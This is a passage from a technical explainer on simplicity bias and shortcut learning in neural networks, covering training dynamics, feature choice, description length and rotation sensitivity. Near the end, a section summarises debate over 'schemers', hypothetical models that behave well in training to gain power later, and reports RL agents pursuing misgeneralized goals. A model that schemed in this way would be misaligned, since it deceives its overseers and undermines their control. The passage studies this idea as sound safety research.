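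On the level stretches, the network is near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains why the functions at these points are simple. Every stationary point of a narrow network has counterparts in any wider network of the same type. In many networks, we can construct a counterpart by adding a unit with all its weights at zero. Two units with identical weights also receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and the network behaves as if it had one unit fewer. Training from small weights can stay close to such configurations, moving from a saddle with one effective unit to a saddle with two, and so on.

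The theory covers fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. A function counts as simple if few units are enough to compute it. This means few kinks for a two-layer ReLU network, few filters for a convolutional network, and few attention heads (the separate attention computations within a layer) for a transformer. By this measure, a network that adds units one at a time learns simple functions first by definition. The result is informative because training often does add them one or a few at a time, although all of them are available from the start.

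The mechanism varies between architectures. In linear networks, some directions grow faster than others, as in the example above. In a simplified form of attention, a head's growth rate increases with its size, so small initial differences between heads become large. If a weight grows according to $dv/dt = v^2$ and starts at 0.01, it reaches 1 at $t = 99$. A weight that starts at 0.009 has reached only 0.08 by then. This predicts that adding heads shortens the level stretches, because the largest initial values are closer together, while widening a linear network has little effect. The researchers confirmed this in simulations.

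Stages don't always appear, and large random initial weights usually prevent them. Tanh networks probably don't go through them in general, even from small weights, because their early configurations don't confine them to behaving like narrower networks.

The analysis of training also covers only two-layer networks. For deep ReLU networks, *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that along the best direction for the first escape from zero, the weight matrix of layer $\ell$ has one singular value at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times as large as any other, so a single direction increasingly dominates in deeper layers. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes a proof for the whole course of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

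Learning simple parts first can also help a network learn complex ones. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, define the "leap" of a target, roughly the largest number of new inputs that a network must discover at once. With inputs coded as 1 and −1, the product $x_1x_2x_3$ has a leap of 3. The sum $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ has a leap of 1, because each term adds only one new input. They conjecture that, with $d$ inputs, training time grows roughly as $d$ to the power of the leap, or as $d^2$ if the leap is smaller than 2, and they prove a version of this for certain two-layer networks. With 100 inputs, this scaling gives about a million for the product and 10,000 for the sum.

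### Simple statistics of the data

Networks also use simple statistics of their inputs before more complicated ones. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, call this a distributional simplicity bias. They made artificial versions of CIFAR-10, the crudest of which preserved only the average image of each class and the covariances between pixels. These images look like coloured noise to a person, yet for about the first 50 training steps, a residual network trained on them was as accurate on real photographs as one trained on the photographs. With more realistic artificial images, produced by two kinds of image generator, the accuracies matched for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

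The researchers analysed a single unit whose decision boundary is always a straight line. While the unit's outputs are small, the gradient depends mainly on the difference between the class averages, so the line first turns to separate them. Later the covariances affect the line's direction, and then higher-order statistics do. The function comes to depend on more detailed properties of the data without becoming more complex.

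Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on altered ones. They changed images from one CIFAR-10 class as little as possible to make their averages and covariances match those of a second class. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of convolutional network assigned over 40% of the altered images to the second class, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Later in training the effect faded, and the share assigned to the second class often fell below 10%.

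This is compatible with the finding that networks retain the linear classifier they learn early on, because the two studies tested different kinds of images. Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement on ordinary images, while Belrose and colleagues used images that never occur in the original data. A network can keep its early answers on ordinary photographs while completely changing its answers on other images, and held-out accuracy would not reveal the change.

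Language models learn in a similar order. Belrose and colleagues tested the Pythia models on random text that matched real text only in the frequencies of single tokens (words or parts of words) or of pairs of tokens. The models' predictions on this text were best after 64 to 256 training steps, then got worse until about step 1,000. They later improved again, apparently because the models had learned to pick up the pattern from the text they were given.

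Rende, Gerace and colleagues extended this to interactions among larger groups of words in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024). They trained a small BERT-like transformer on Wikipedia text and tested it on artificial text that preserved only interactions among up to a chosen number of words. Performance on text limited to interactions among a few words stopped improving after about 60 passes through the training data, while performance on text that included interactions among more words continued to improve.

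### When the early function lasts

Early stopping is the most direct way to keep a simple function. With a fixed kernel, stopping at $\eta t = 5$ leaves most of the error in any pattern whose eigenvalue is far below 0.2. This helps if those patterns are mostly noise, as in the MNIST experiment with high-frequency waves, but hurts if they contain something the predictor needs. Practitioners usually stop when performance on held-out data is best. That can prevent a network from fitting random label errors, but not from learning a shortcut that also works on the held-out data.

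Small initial weights can have a lasting effect without early stopping. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, studied two-layer networks with a very slightly smoothed ReLU. While the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero for every input, so the units hardly affect one another. Each unit's direction $v$ follows the gradient of the same function,

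$$G(v) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\phi(v, x_i),$$

where $\phi(v,x)$ is the unit's activation and the labels are 1 or −1. Units that line up with the directions where $|G|$ is largest grow fastest, and the others remain negligible. The number of such directions depends on the data, not on the network's width. Tsoy and Konstantinov proved that the large units then keep almost the same directions until their weights reach ordinary size, so a network with thousands of units behaves like one with only a few.

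This proof covers general datasets under some technical conditions, but only the early and middle stages of training. To study the end of training, the researchers used data in four clusters around the points $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The first two clusters have one label and the last two have the other, so no straight line separates the classes. The large units point towards the four clusters. With 20 hidden units, the chance that some cluster has no unit pointing towards it is about 1%. If the corresponding four-unit network converges as expected, the full network also ends with just these four directions. The researchers checked that assumption by experiment but did not prove it. When they trained a network with 4,096 hidden units, almost all the units ended up pointing in one of the four directions.

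Here the early directions are enough to fit all the labels, which is why they can last. The same thing can happen with a shortcut. In a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}},$$

where $m$ is the output multiplied by the correct label. This is 0.5 when the output is zero, but only about 0.00005 when $m = 10$. Once a network has fitted every example using a shortcut, there is little gradient left to teach it anything else.

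Tsoy and Konstantinov tested this on images that joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, with the digit always matching the photograph's class during training. They trained a residual network on these pairs, then shuffled the pairings and trained a linear classifier on the network's internal features to recognise the photographs. The classifier's accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with about 90% for a network trained on photographs alone. When they penalised large weights in the classifier, accuracy fell by about eight percentage points between the 64th and 256th passes through the data. Without the penalty, accuracy didn't fall, but the classifier needed much larger weights, so the information about the photographs had become fainter without disappearing.

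A network that relies on an imperfect shortcut still gets some gradient from its mistakes, and with more data it may learn to correct them. Marty and colleagues use the two-part description length to predict that a network will switch from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature once it has enough examples for the bits saved on labels to exceed the extra bits needed to describe the feature. In their experiments on partly artificial data, networks changed features in the same order as an ideal compressor would. But an imperfect shortcut can still dominate, and Tsoy and Konstantinov found a simplicity bias even when they made the digits in the training images less reliable.

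## When several features predict the label, which one does a network use?

A network usually relies on the feature it can extract most easily, even if another feature predicts the label just as well or somewhat better. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) called this shortcut learning when it is harmful, and argued that it underlies many of deep learning's problems. Researchers still have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that some mean any feature that gives high accuracy on data like the training data, while others mean any feature that small adversarial changes can disrupt. Neither definition explains why a network learns one feature and not another. The best evidence on that comes from artificial data, where researchers control how well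 each feature predicts the label and how hard it is to extract.

### Simple features beside complex ones

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues built a dataset with 50 coordinates, each of which predicts the label perfectly on its own. The first coordinate lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so one cut separates the classes. On each of the other 49, the classes alternate across five regions, or slabs, so separating them takes four cuts. The researchers also rotated the data at random, so that no network input matched a single coordinate.

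To find out which coordinates a trained network used, the researchers replaced a coordinate's value in each test example with its value in another example chosen at random. This keeps the values realistic but destroys their connection to the label. The table shows the results for a network with 2,000 hidden units, where a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Simplest feature | Other features | Simplest feature randomised | All others randomised |
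|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 49 with 5 slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| linear | 249 with 5 slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 slabs | 49 with 7 slabs | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 5 slabs | 249 with 7 slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Randomising 249 perfectly predictive coordinates had no effect. Without the simplest coordinate, the networks reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples, so they could learn these 249. The last two rows show that networks favour the simplest feature even when it isn't linear. Convolutional and recurrent networks gave the same result.

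The researchers also introduced the joined images of digits and vehicles that Zhang and colleagues later used to test their complexity penalty. Four standard image networks all relied entirely on the digit. This is slightly weaker evidence than the slab experiments, because the digit was more predictive than the vehicle photograph as well as simpler. One of the networks reached only 95.4% accuracy when it had to classify the photographs alone.

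Shah and colleagues also proved a result of this kind for a network with one hidden layer. In the proof, the linear coordinate is 1 or −1. The slab coordinate is 0 for one class and either 1 or −1 for the other, and the remaining coordinates are noise. While the weights are small, the gradient along a coordinate depends mainly on the average product of that coordinate and the label. This average is 1 for the linear coordinate and 0 for the slab coordinate, whose positive and negative values cancel. The weights on the linear coordinate therefore grow immediately, while those on the slab coordinate hardly move.

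The proof uses the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y f(x))$, which is zero once the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. The network achieves this with the linear coordinate within a few steps, and after that there is no gradient left for learning the slabs. With $d$ coordinates, the weights on the linear one end up larger by a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result for a case where the intended feature is the parity of two inputs.

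### The cost in margin and robustness

A network that uses only one of many good features has a smaller margin than it could have. Suppose that shifting any coordinate by 0.1 reverses what it indicates about the label. If the network uses only the linear coordinate, a shift of 0.1 changes its answer. If it took a majority vote of all 50 coordinates, changing its answer would require shifting at least 25 of them by 0.1 each, a Euclidean distance of $0.1\sqrt{25} = 0.5$. With 5,000 coordinates, the distance would be 5. The voting classifier's margin grows as $\sqrt d$, while the linear classifier's margin stays the same.

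Here the largest margin requires a nonlinear boundary, which the networks never found. This contrasts with the well-known result that, in linear networks, gradient descent on separable data converges to the linear classifier with the largest margin. Researchers have often used that result to explain why networks generalise.

As expected, the small margin left the networks vulnerable to small perturbations. The researchers looked for a single small perturbation that would ruin a network's accuracy when added to every input. Almost all of the perturbation they found (99.6% for the linear and 5-slab data, 99.3% for the images) fell on the simplest feature. Nearly the same perturbation worked against fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, presumably because they had all learned the same feature.

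Relying on one feature also makes failures harder to notice. When the researchers randomised the complex features, so that they often contradicted the simple one, the networks' outputs were as confident as before. A monitoring system that flags unusually low confidence would miss the conflict. In the bird and car example, a network that relies on the background would label a bird on a street as a car with the same confidence as it labels any car.

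Two common remedies didn't help much. Combining the predictions of several independently trained networks made little difference because they all relied on the same feature. Adversarial training, which adds perturbed examples to the training set, increased the margin somewhat, but the networks' predictions still didn't depend on the complex features. Methods that force models to differ, such as the gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues, can do better. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks in rounds while constraining the strongest directions in their weights. On the images of digits and photographs, networks from later rounds contained more information about the photographs. But ensembles built this way did no better than ordinary ensembles on a more practical test with shifted images.

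### A simple feature that predicts less well

So far the simple feature has been at least as accurate as the others. Shah and colleagues also tested a case where it was less accurate. They placed 10% of the examples at random in the gap between the classes, where the linear coordinate gives no information, so a classifier using only that coordinate could be right at most 95% of the time. The other 49 coordinates had seven slabs each and still predicted the label perfectly.

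The networks' test accuracy was about 95%. It stayed there when the researchers randomised all the seven-slab coordinates, but fell to 50% when they randomised the linear one. The same networks reached 100% when trained without the linear coordinate, so including it made them less accurate. The researchers had searched over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay to find the best settings, but they don't claim that every version of gradient descent would have this problem.

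The learned predictor has a measurably higher risk than the best one, so strictly speaking this isn't underspecification. The preference for simple features does more than choose between equally good predictors. The networks' training accuracy was mostly above 99%, so they had fitted nearly all of the ambiguous examples too. They must have memorised most of these, because what they learned from them didn't help on new examples. The linear classifier that Nakkiran and colleagues analysed behaves similarly.

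### Features that are already easy to read

Counting linear pieces only works for features whose boundaries we know. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used a measure that doesn't require knowing them. They trained a linear classifier to recognise a feature of the input from the activations of an upper layer in an untrained network. If the classifier does well, the feature is easy to read from the network even before training.

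Their images each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. In untrained networks of two types, colour was the easiest feature to read, followed by shape and then texture. The researchers then trained networks on images in which two of the features both predicted the label perfectly. The order was the same after training, with colour much easier to read than shape, and shape easier than texture. The harder-to-read feature of the pair sometimes became even harder to read than it had been in the untrained network, although it predicted the label perfectly.

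This order varies between datasets. Networks trained on ImageNet are known for relying on texture more than shape, the reverse of what happened here. Whether texture is simpler than shape therefore depends on the textures, the shapes and the rest of the image.

In a second experiment, the inputs were 32 bits long. Half of the bits encoded an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half encoded a hard feature, which requires computing a parity. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. When the easy feature was only slightly better than chance, the networks relied on the hard one. But when the easy feature agreed with the label 80% of the time, they already relied more on it, even though the hard feature was still more predictive. The training set had only 256 examples, which may have favoured the easy feature, since a parity takes more data to learn.

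How easily we can read a feature from a network is an imperfect guide to whether the network uses it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to output two features separately. The easy feature was the value of one input bit, and the hard one was the parity of four others. The networks computed both perfectly on unseen inputs, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer's activations. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Anyone who looked only at the main patterns of activity would conclude that the networks computed just the easy feature. Randomising each feature and checking whether the output changes, as Shah and colleagues did, is a more direct test.

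### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. To vary these independently, the researchers generated two numbers for each example, a shortcut feature $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$. Each tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A feature's predictivity $\rho$ is the probability that its sign matches the label. The network receives the 100-dimensional input

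$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. The numbers $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ control the features' availability by making them larger or smaller in the input. Another way to make a feature less available is to pass it through a random nonlinear network first, so that the learner has to undo this transformation.

When both features are noisy, the statistically best classifier uses both. The researchers therefore compared each trained network with that classifier and called any extra reliance on $z_s$ the network's shortcut bias, which can range from −1 to 1.

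With both predictivities at 0.9, the networks relied too much on whichever feature was larger in the input. When the shortcut was 64 times as large as the other feature, they were still biased towards it even when its predictivity was only 0.85. The bias was stronger in deeper networks, and stronger in networks with ReLU or tanh units than in linear ones. Both features are equally simple by the count of linear pieces, whatever the value of $\alpha_s$, since one cut is enough for either. So simplicity in this sense can't explain the preference.

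Size had a similar effect in images. The researchers trained an 18-layer residual network on images of a circle and a square, each with a colour that predicted the label. The network relied too heavily on the larger object, and when the availability ratio was 4, it did so even if that object was less predictive. This may be one reason networks learn backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object in the foreground.

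Results on more realistic images support that explanation. In one set of experiments, researchers varied how often the background of a bird photograph matched the type of bird, while the bird itself predicted the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell far more than it would for the statistically best classifier. Accuracy recovered somewhat when the researchers made the bird larger, removed patches of the background or took away the background's colour, even though none of these changes affects how well the bird predicts the label.

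Hermann and colleagues also offer a theory based on the neural tangent kernel of a very wide two-layer network. Let $a_i$ be the size of feature $i$ in the input and $\mu_i$ its average value in the positive class, which is larger for more predictive features. In their analysis, a ReLU network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2.$$

Predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85 correspond to $\mu = 1.28$ and $\mu = 1.04$, respectively. The network therefore favours the less predictive feature once it is about 1.24 times as large as the other. This result gives the direction of the bias but not its strength, which could be tiny near the threshold. The difference first appears in the ninth derivative of the paper's measure, and the analysis uses a quadratic approximation of the kernel.

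The theory also concludes that linear networks have no availability bias, but this conclusion depends on its sensitivity measure. In the same calculation, the linear network's output is proportional to $a_1^2\mu_1 z_1 + a_2^2\mu_2 z_2$, which depends heavily on the larger feature. The measure reflects only changes in the predictor's shape, and in the linear case rescaling the features changes only its overall size. The linear networks in the experiments probably had little bias because both features were noisy, so there was a single best way to weigh them, which enough training will find at any scale. When two features match the label perfectly, as in the example with birds and cars, no single weighting is best, and a linear predictor favours the larger feature.

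### How the amount of data changes the choice

The prediction of Marty and colleagues that a network will switch away from an imperfect shortcut once it has enough data comes from a simple formula. In two-part description length, the expected cost of a candidate predictor $p$ is

$$\text{cost}(p) = L(p) + N\,e(p).$$

Here $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor $p$, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $e(p)$ is the average number of bits per label beyond what the best possible predictor would need. An ideal compressor picks the predictor that requires the fewest bits in total.

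Suppose that a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per label, while a robust rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.05. The two costs are equal when

$$100 + 0.5N = 1{,}000 + 0.05N,$$

which gives $N = 2{,}000$. With less data the shortcut is cheaper, and with more data the robust rule is. Now add a third predictor that takes 10,000 bits to describe and wastes none, because it also uses hidden clues to where each example came from. It becomes cheaper than the robust rule at $N = 180{,}000$.

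| Training examples | Shortcut (bits) | Robust rule (bits) | Rule with hidden clues (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 1,010 | 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 10,000 |
| 20,000 | 10,100 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 200,000 | 100,100 | 11,000 | 10,000 |

If the hidden clues are misleading in a new setting, the predictor is robust only when trained on between 2,000 and 180,000 examples, so collecting more data of the same kind helps up to a point and then makes the predictor less robust.

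Marty and colleagues looked for both switches in experiments with coloured digits. They trained a small MLP to classify whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. Each image belonged to one of two environments, which paired red and green with the labels in opposite ways. In the version with a simple shortcut, three quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour alone predicted the label correctly 75% of the time, while the digit's shape always did. Given only the colour, each label still takes about 0.81 bits to encode. As expected, the network relied on colour when the training set was small and on shape when it was large.

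To study the second switch, they divided the images equally between the environments, which made colour useless by itself. They reversed 15% of the labels before choosing the colours, so shape predicted the label only 85% of the time. They then replaced the last column of pixels in each image with a watermark, one of 50 black-and-white patterns used only in that image's environment. A network that had memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment and then work out the label exactly from the colour.

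With a moderate amount of data, the network relied on shape because the watermarks were hard to learn. It learned them when given more data and then relied less on shape, which made it less robust. This is a structural failure, like the case of surgical ink in skin photographs, because the watermark predictor is the best one for the training distribution.

Changing the task moved the switches in the predicted directions. The network stopped using colour sooner when colour was noisier, and it switched away from shape later when the set of watermarks was larger. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed training-set sizes for the switches had a correlation of 0.976. The switches were more gradual than in the theory, which assumes each predictor uses only one feature, whereas a real network can use a mixture.

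The researchers measured $L(p)$ with a prequential code, which counts the extra bits a network needs while it is still learning, on data in which only one feature at a time was informative. By this measure, a feature is simple if the network can learn it from few examples. The correlation is therefore good evidence that how quickly a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it will use when several are informative, but much weaker evidence that networks favour short programs.

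The formula also shows why more data can't fix a perfect shortcut. If two predictors waste the same number of bits per label, their total bits grow at the same rate, and the simpler one needs fewer however large $N$ becomes. This applies to the slab experiments where every feature was perfect. In the experiment with the noisy linear coordinate, relying on that coordinate wastes about 0.1 bits per label, so an ideal compressor would switch to the slabs given enough examples, but Shah and colleagues' networks didn't. The experiment doesn't show whether they had too few examples to make up for the extra complexity of the slabs or gradient descent got stuck on the simpler feature.

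Gradient descent can escape an imperfect shortcut because the examples that fit it soon contribute almost no gradient. Suppose one example in 100 contradicts the shortcut, and the network follows the shortcut with a logit of magnitude 10 on every example. With cross-entropy loss, the exception then has more than 200 times as much weight in the gradient as the other 99 examples together. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that this can be enough to overcome the simplicity bias in sufficiently capable models. However, the network might still memorise the exceptions, and the mechanism can't help if there are none.

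### Learned goals in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards rather than labelled answers, and rewards can be just as ambiguous. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it starts on the left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. In a similar experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the result, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying its position within the last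 fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape, as Hermann and Lampinen's image classifiers had.

Some writers on AI safety use simplicity to predict the goals of much more capable systems. Carlsmith (2023), in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, examines the argument that training might produce a "schemer", a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, so training could pick a very simple one, whereas a well-behaved model needs a more specific goal. Carlsmith considers two measures of simplicity, the length of a program that does what the network does and the number of parameters the network uses to do it.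 By the second measure, the schemer's advantage looks tiny. A capable model already needs concepts such as honesty, so the only extra parameters are those that point to one of these concepts as the goal. Choosing among $2^{50}$ concepts takes at most 50 bits on average, which at one parameter per bit is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals, but that the difference may be very small.

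Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that if "simple" means having a short description in an efficient code, it just means "likely", so our intuitions about simple goals prove nothing. They add that networks favour low-frequency functions, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. They also argue that the same reasoning would favour networks that memorise their training data and output a constant everywhere else, which isn't what happens. This last argument is unconvincing if simplicity means program length, because the program would have to include the memorised answers. For the 992 four-digit additions in their example, a plain table of answers would take about 14,000 bits, far more than a short program for addition. The objection about frequency is better, but it uses a different measure from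 Carlsmith's, and a function with a very short program, such as parity, can change its output at every flip of a bit. Frequency also depends on the coordinates, so a cue that is subtle in the text a model reads might be a large difference in its internal representation. Neither essay measures the program length, number of parameters needed or frequency for the goals of a trained model.

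## Why can rescaling or rotating the input change what a network learns?

Rescaling or rotating the inputs loses no information, but it changes the gradients that training follows. Gradient descent relies more on inputs with larger values. The effect of rotation depends on the architecture and the optimiser. On average over random seeds, rotation makes no difference to an MLP trained by plain gradient descent, but it can stop a convolutional network from learning a very simple rule.

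An image can be treated as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where each pixel value is one coordinate. Rotating the input means rotating the points in this space, not turning the picture on its side, and a typical rotation mixes all the pixels together. The result looks like static to a person, but the rotation is easy to undo and preserves the distances and angles between images.

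### A linear model with one training example

Suppose the predictor is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and the only training example is $(1,1)$ with label 1. Any weights that add up to 1 fit it. Each step of gradient descent on squared error changes the weights by a multiple of the input, so weights that start at zero stay proportional to $(1,1)$ and end at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, where each input contributes half of the prediction. This is the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ of any that fit.

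Now multiply the second input by 10, so the example becomes $(1,10)$. The weights stay proportional to $(1,10)$ and end at $(\tfrac{1}{101}, \tfrac{10}{101})$, and the second input supplies $10 \times \tfrac{10}{101} = \tfrac{100}{101}$ of the prediction. It contributes 100 times as much as the first input because its weight grows ten times as fast and is then multiplied by an input ten times as large. This is why, in the example with birds and cars, a larger scale for the background moved the output for a bird on a street from 0 almost to −1.

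A rotation leaves the minimum-norm predictions unchanged. Gradient descent from zero gives weights of the form $\sum_i c_i x_i$, a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the output at a new input $x$ is

$$f(x) = \sum_i c_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

A rotation preserves the lengths of the inputs and the angles between them, so it doesn't change the inner products $x_i \cdot x$. The coefficients $c_i$ depend only on the labels and on inner products between training inputs, so they don't change either. For instance, a rotation by 45 degrees takes $(1,1)$ to $(\sqrt2, 0)$ and the bird on a street, $(1,-1)$, to $(0,-\sqrt2)$. The weights become $(1/\sqrt2, 0)$, and the output for the bird on a street is still 0.

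Practitioners often rescale every input to the same variance before training. This removes the effect of the units, but it assumes that all the inputs are equally important.

### Rotation symmetry in an MLP

The same symmetry holds for a deep MLP with random starting weights. Its first layer multiplies the input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. If we replace every input $x$ with its rotation $Ux$, a network with first-layer weights $WU^\top$ gives the same outputs as before, because $WU^\top U x = Wx$.

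Gradient descent preserves this match between the two networks at every step. The gradient for $W$ is a sum of terms $\delta x^\top$, where $\delta$ is the error signal that reaches the first layer, and on rotated data each term becomes $\delta x^\top U^\top$, so the updates rotate in the same way as the weights. Independent Gaussian weights have the same distribution before and after a rotation, so training on rotated data produces each predictor with the same probability as training on the original data. A particular seed may still give different results on the original and rotated data.

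*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) proved this for MLPs of any depth and width. The proof also covers reflections and allows momentum, weight decay and a changing learning rate.

A learner with this symmetry treats rotated data like the original, so it can't exploit the meaning of individual coordinates. Suppose that each input has one nonzero coordinate, which is 1 or −1, and that the label is the sign of that coordinate. In the training set, the nonzero coordinate appears in only half of the possible positions. For any other position, flipping the sign of that coordinate is a reflection that leaves every training example unchanged, so the learner is equally likely to answer 1 for an input there and for its negative. Its accuracy on those inputs is therefore no better than chance, and its overall error is at least 25%.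 A convolutional network that applies one shared weight at every position and adds up the results can learn the rule from a single example.

The gap is larger on a harder task, where the inputs are Gaussian noise and the label depends on whether the squares of the first half of the coordinates add up to more than those of the second half. Li and colleagues proved that the number of examples an MLP needs grows as $d^2$, while the number a suitable convolutional network needs doesn't grow with $d$. Colour images of 32 × 32 pixels have $d = 3{,}072$ coordinates, so $d^2$ is about 9.4 million, though the theory doesn't specify the constant factor. Convolutional networks also consistently did better than MLPs in experiments on noise and on CIFAR-10 photographs, where the label depended on which of two colour channels had the larger norm.

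A convolution breaks the symmetry because its filters combine neighbouring pixels and use the same weights everywhere. After a rotation $U$ that mixes all the pixels, the network would need the weights $WU^\top$ to compute the same function as before, but this matrix is usually not a convolution.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

The optimiser can break the symmetry even in an MLP. Adam, a variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. In the linear example, it therefore changes both weights by the same amount at each step, whatever the scale of the inputs. On the example $(1,10)$ the weights end at $(\tfrac{1}{11}, \tfrac{1}{11})$, so the second input supplies 10/11 of the prediction, compared with 100/101 under plain gradient descent. Adam is therefore less sensitive to the units here.

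Adam is more sensitive to rotation, however. A rotation by about 37 degrees takes $(1,1)$ to $(1.4, 0.2)$ and the bird on a street to $(0.2, -1.4)$. Gradient descent finds the weights $(0.7, 0.1)$, which still give 0 for the bird on a street. Adam keeps its two weights equal and finds $(0.625, 0.625)$, which give −0.75 instead of the 0 it would have reached without the rotation.

*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) proves that rotating the space of weights only rotates the path that stochastic gradient descent follows, and illustrates that this isn't true of Adam. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) measures the difference on a model that writes a matrix as the product of two factors. Rotating the internal coordinates of the starting factors changed the matrix that Adam found by about a third of its size, while gradient descent found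 the same matrix up to rounding error. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs didn't change the matrix that Adam found.

Sensitivity to scale also depends on the optimiser. Newton's method uses the curvature of the loss to choose its steps. According to Li and colleagues, it is unaffected by any invertible linear change of the inputs, provided the first layer starts at zero.

### Linear tasks that convolutional networks fail

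Pooling is a simple way for an architecture to favour some directions over others. Suppose a layer replaces two neighbouring values $(a,b)$ with their average. The pattern $(1,1)$ becomes 1, but $(1,-1)$ becomes 0 and disappears. Rotating the data by 90° turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,1)$. A network that starts with this layer could therefore learn a rule from the rotated data that it can't learn from the original. An MLP that receives both values can learn either version equally well.

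Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, tested whether such preferences matter in ordinary image classifiers. They built a family of datasets $\mathcal{D}(v)$, one for each direction $v$ of length 1 in the space of images. Every example has the form

$$x = \epsilon\, y\, v + w, \qquad w \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\ \sigma^2(I - vv^\top)\big),$$

where the label $y$ is 1 or −1 and $w$ is Gaussian noise at right angles to $v$. Since the noise has no component along $v$, the sign of $v \cdot x$ always equals the label. The datasets differ only by a rotation, so they are equally hard for any learner with rotation symmetry.

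The main experiment used 32 × 32 greyscale images, with $\epsilon = 1$ and $\sigma = 3$. The useful part of each image had length 1, while the noise had a typical length of about 96. For $v$, the researchers used wave patterns of different frequencies and orientations. They trained four convolutional networks on 10,000 examples from each dataset and tested them on another 10,000.

Logistic regression, a linear classifier, was always right. The convolutional networks generalised well for some wave patterns and poorly for others, even though all except the oldest design, LeNet, had fitted nearly every training example. Even DenseNet-121, which has 121 layers, generalised on only a few of the datasets.

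The comparison favours logistic regression, because a linear classifier with 1,024 weights can usually fit arbitrary labels on only about 2,000 noise images. To fit 10,000, it has to find something close to $v$. A large convolutional network can fit all 10,000 labels using the noise, so its inductive bias determines which solution it returns, and here that bias depends on the direction of $v$. Without noise, the networks other than LeNet generalised on every dataset, but with a small amount of noise they took much longer to fit some datasets than others.

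Removing all the pooling layers made accuracy similar across the wave patterns. This is also evidence that excess capacity did not cause the failures, because removing pooling increased the networks' capacity but improved their test accuracy.

### Lost information and slow learning

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe two ways a layer can favour a direction. It can lose information about the other directions, or keep that information but make it slow to learn.

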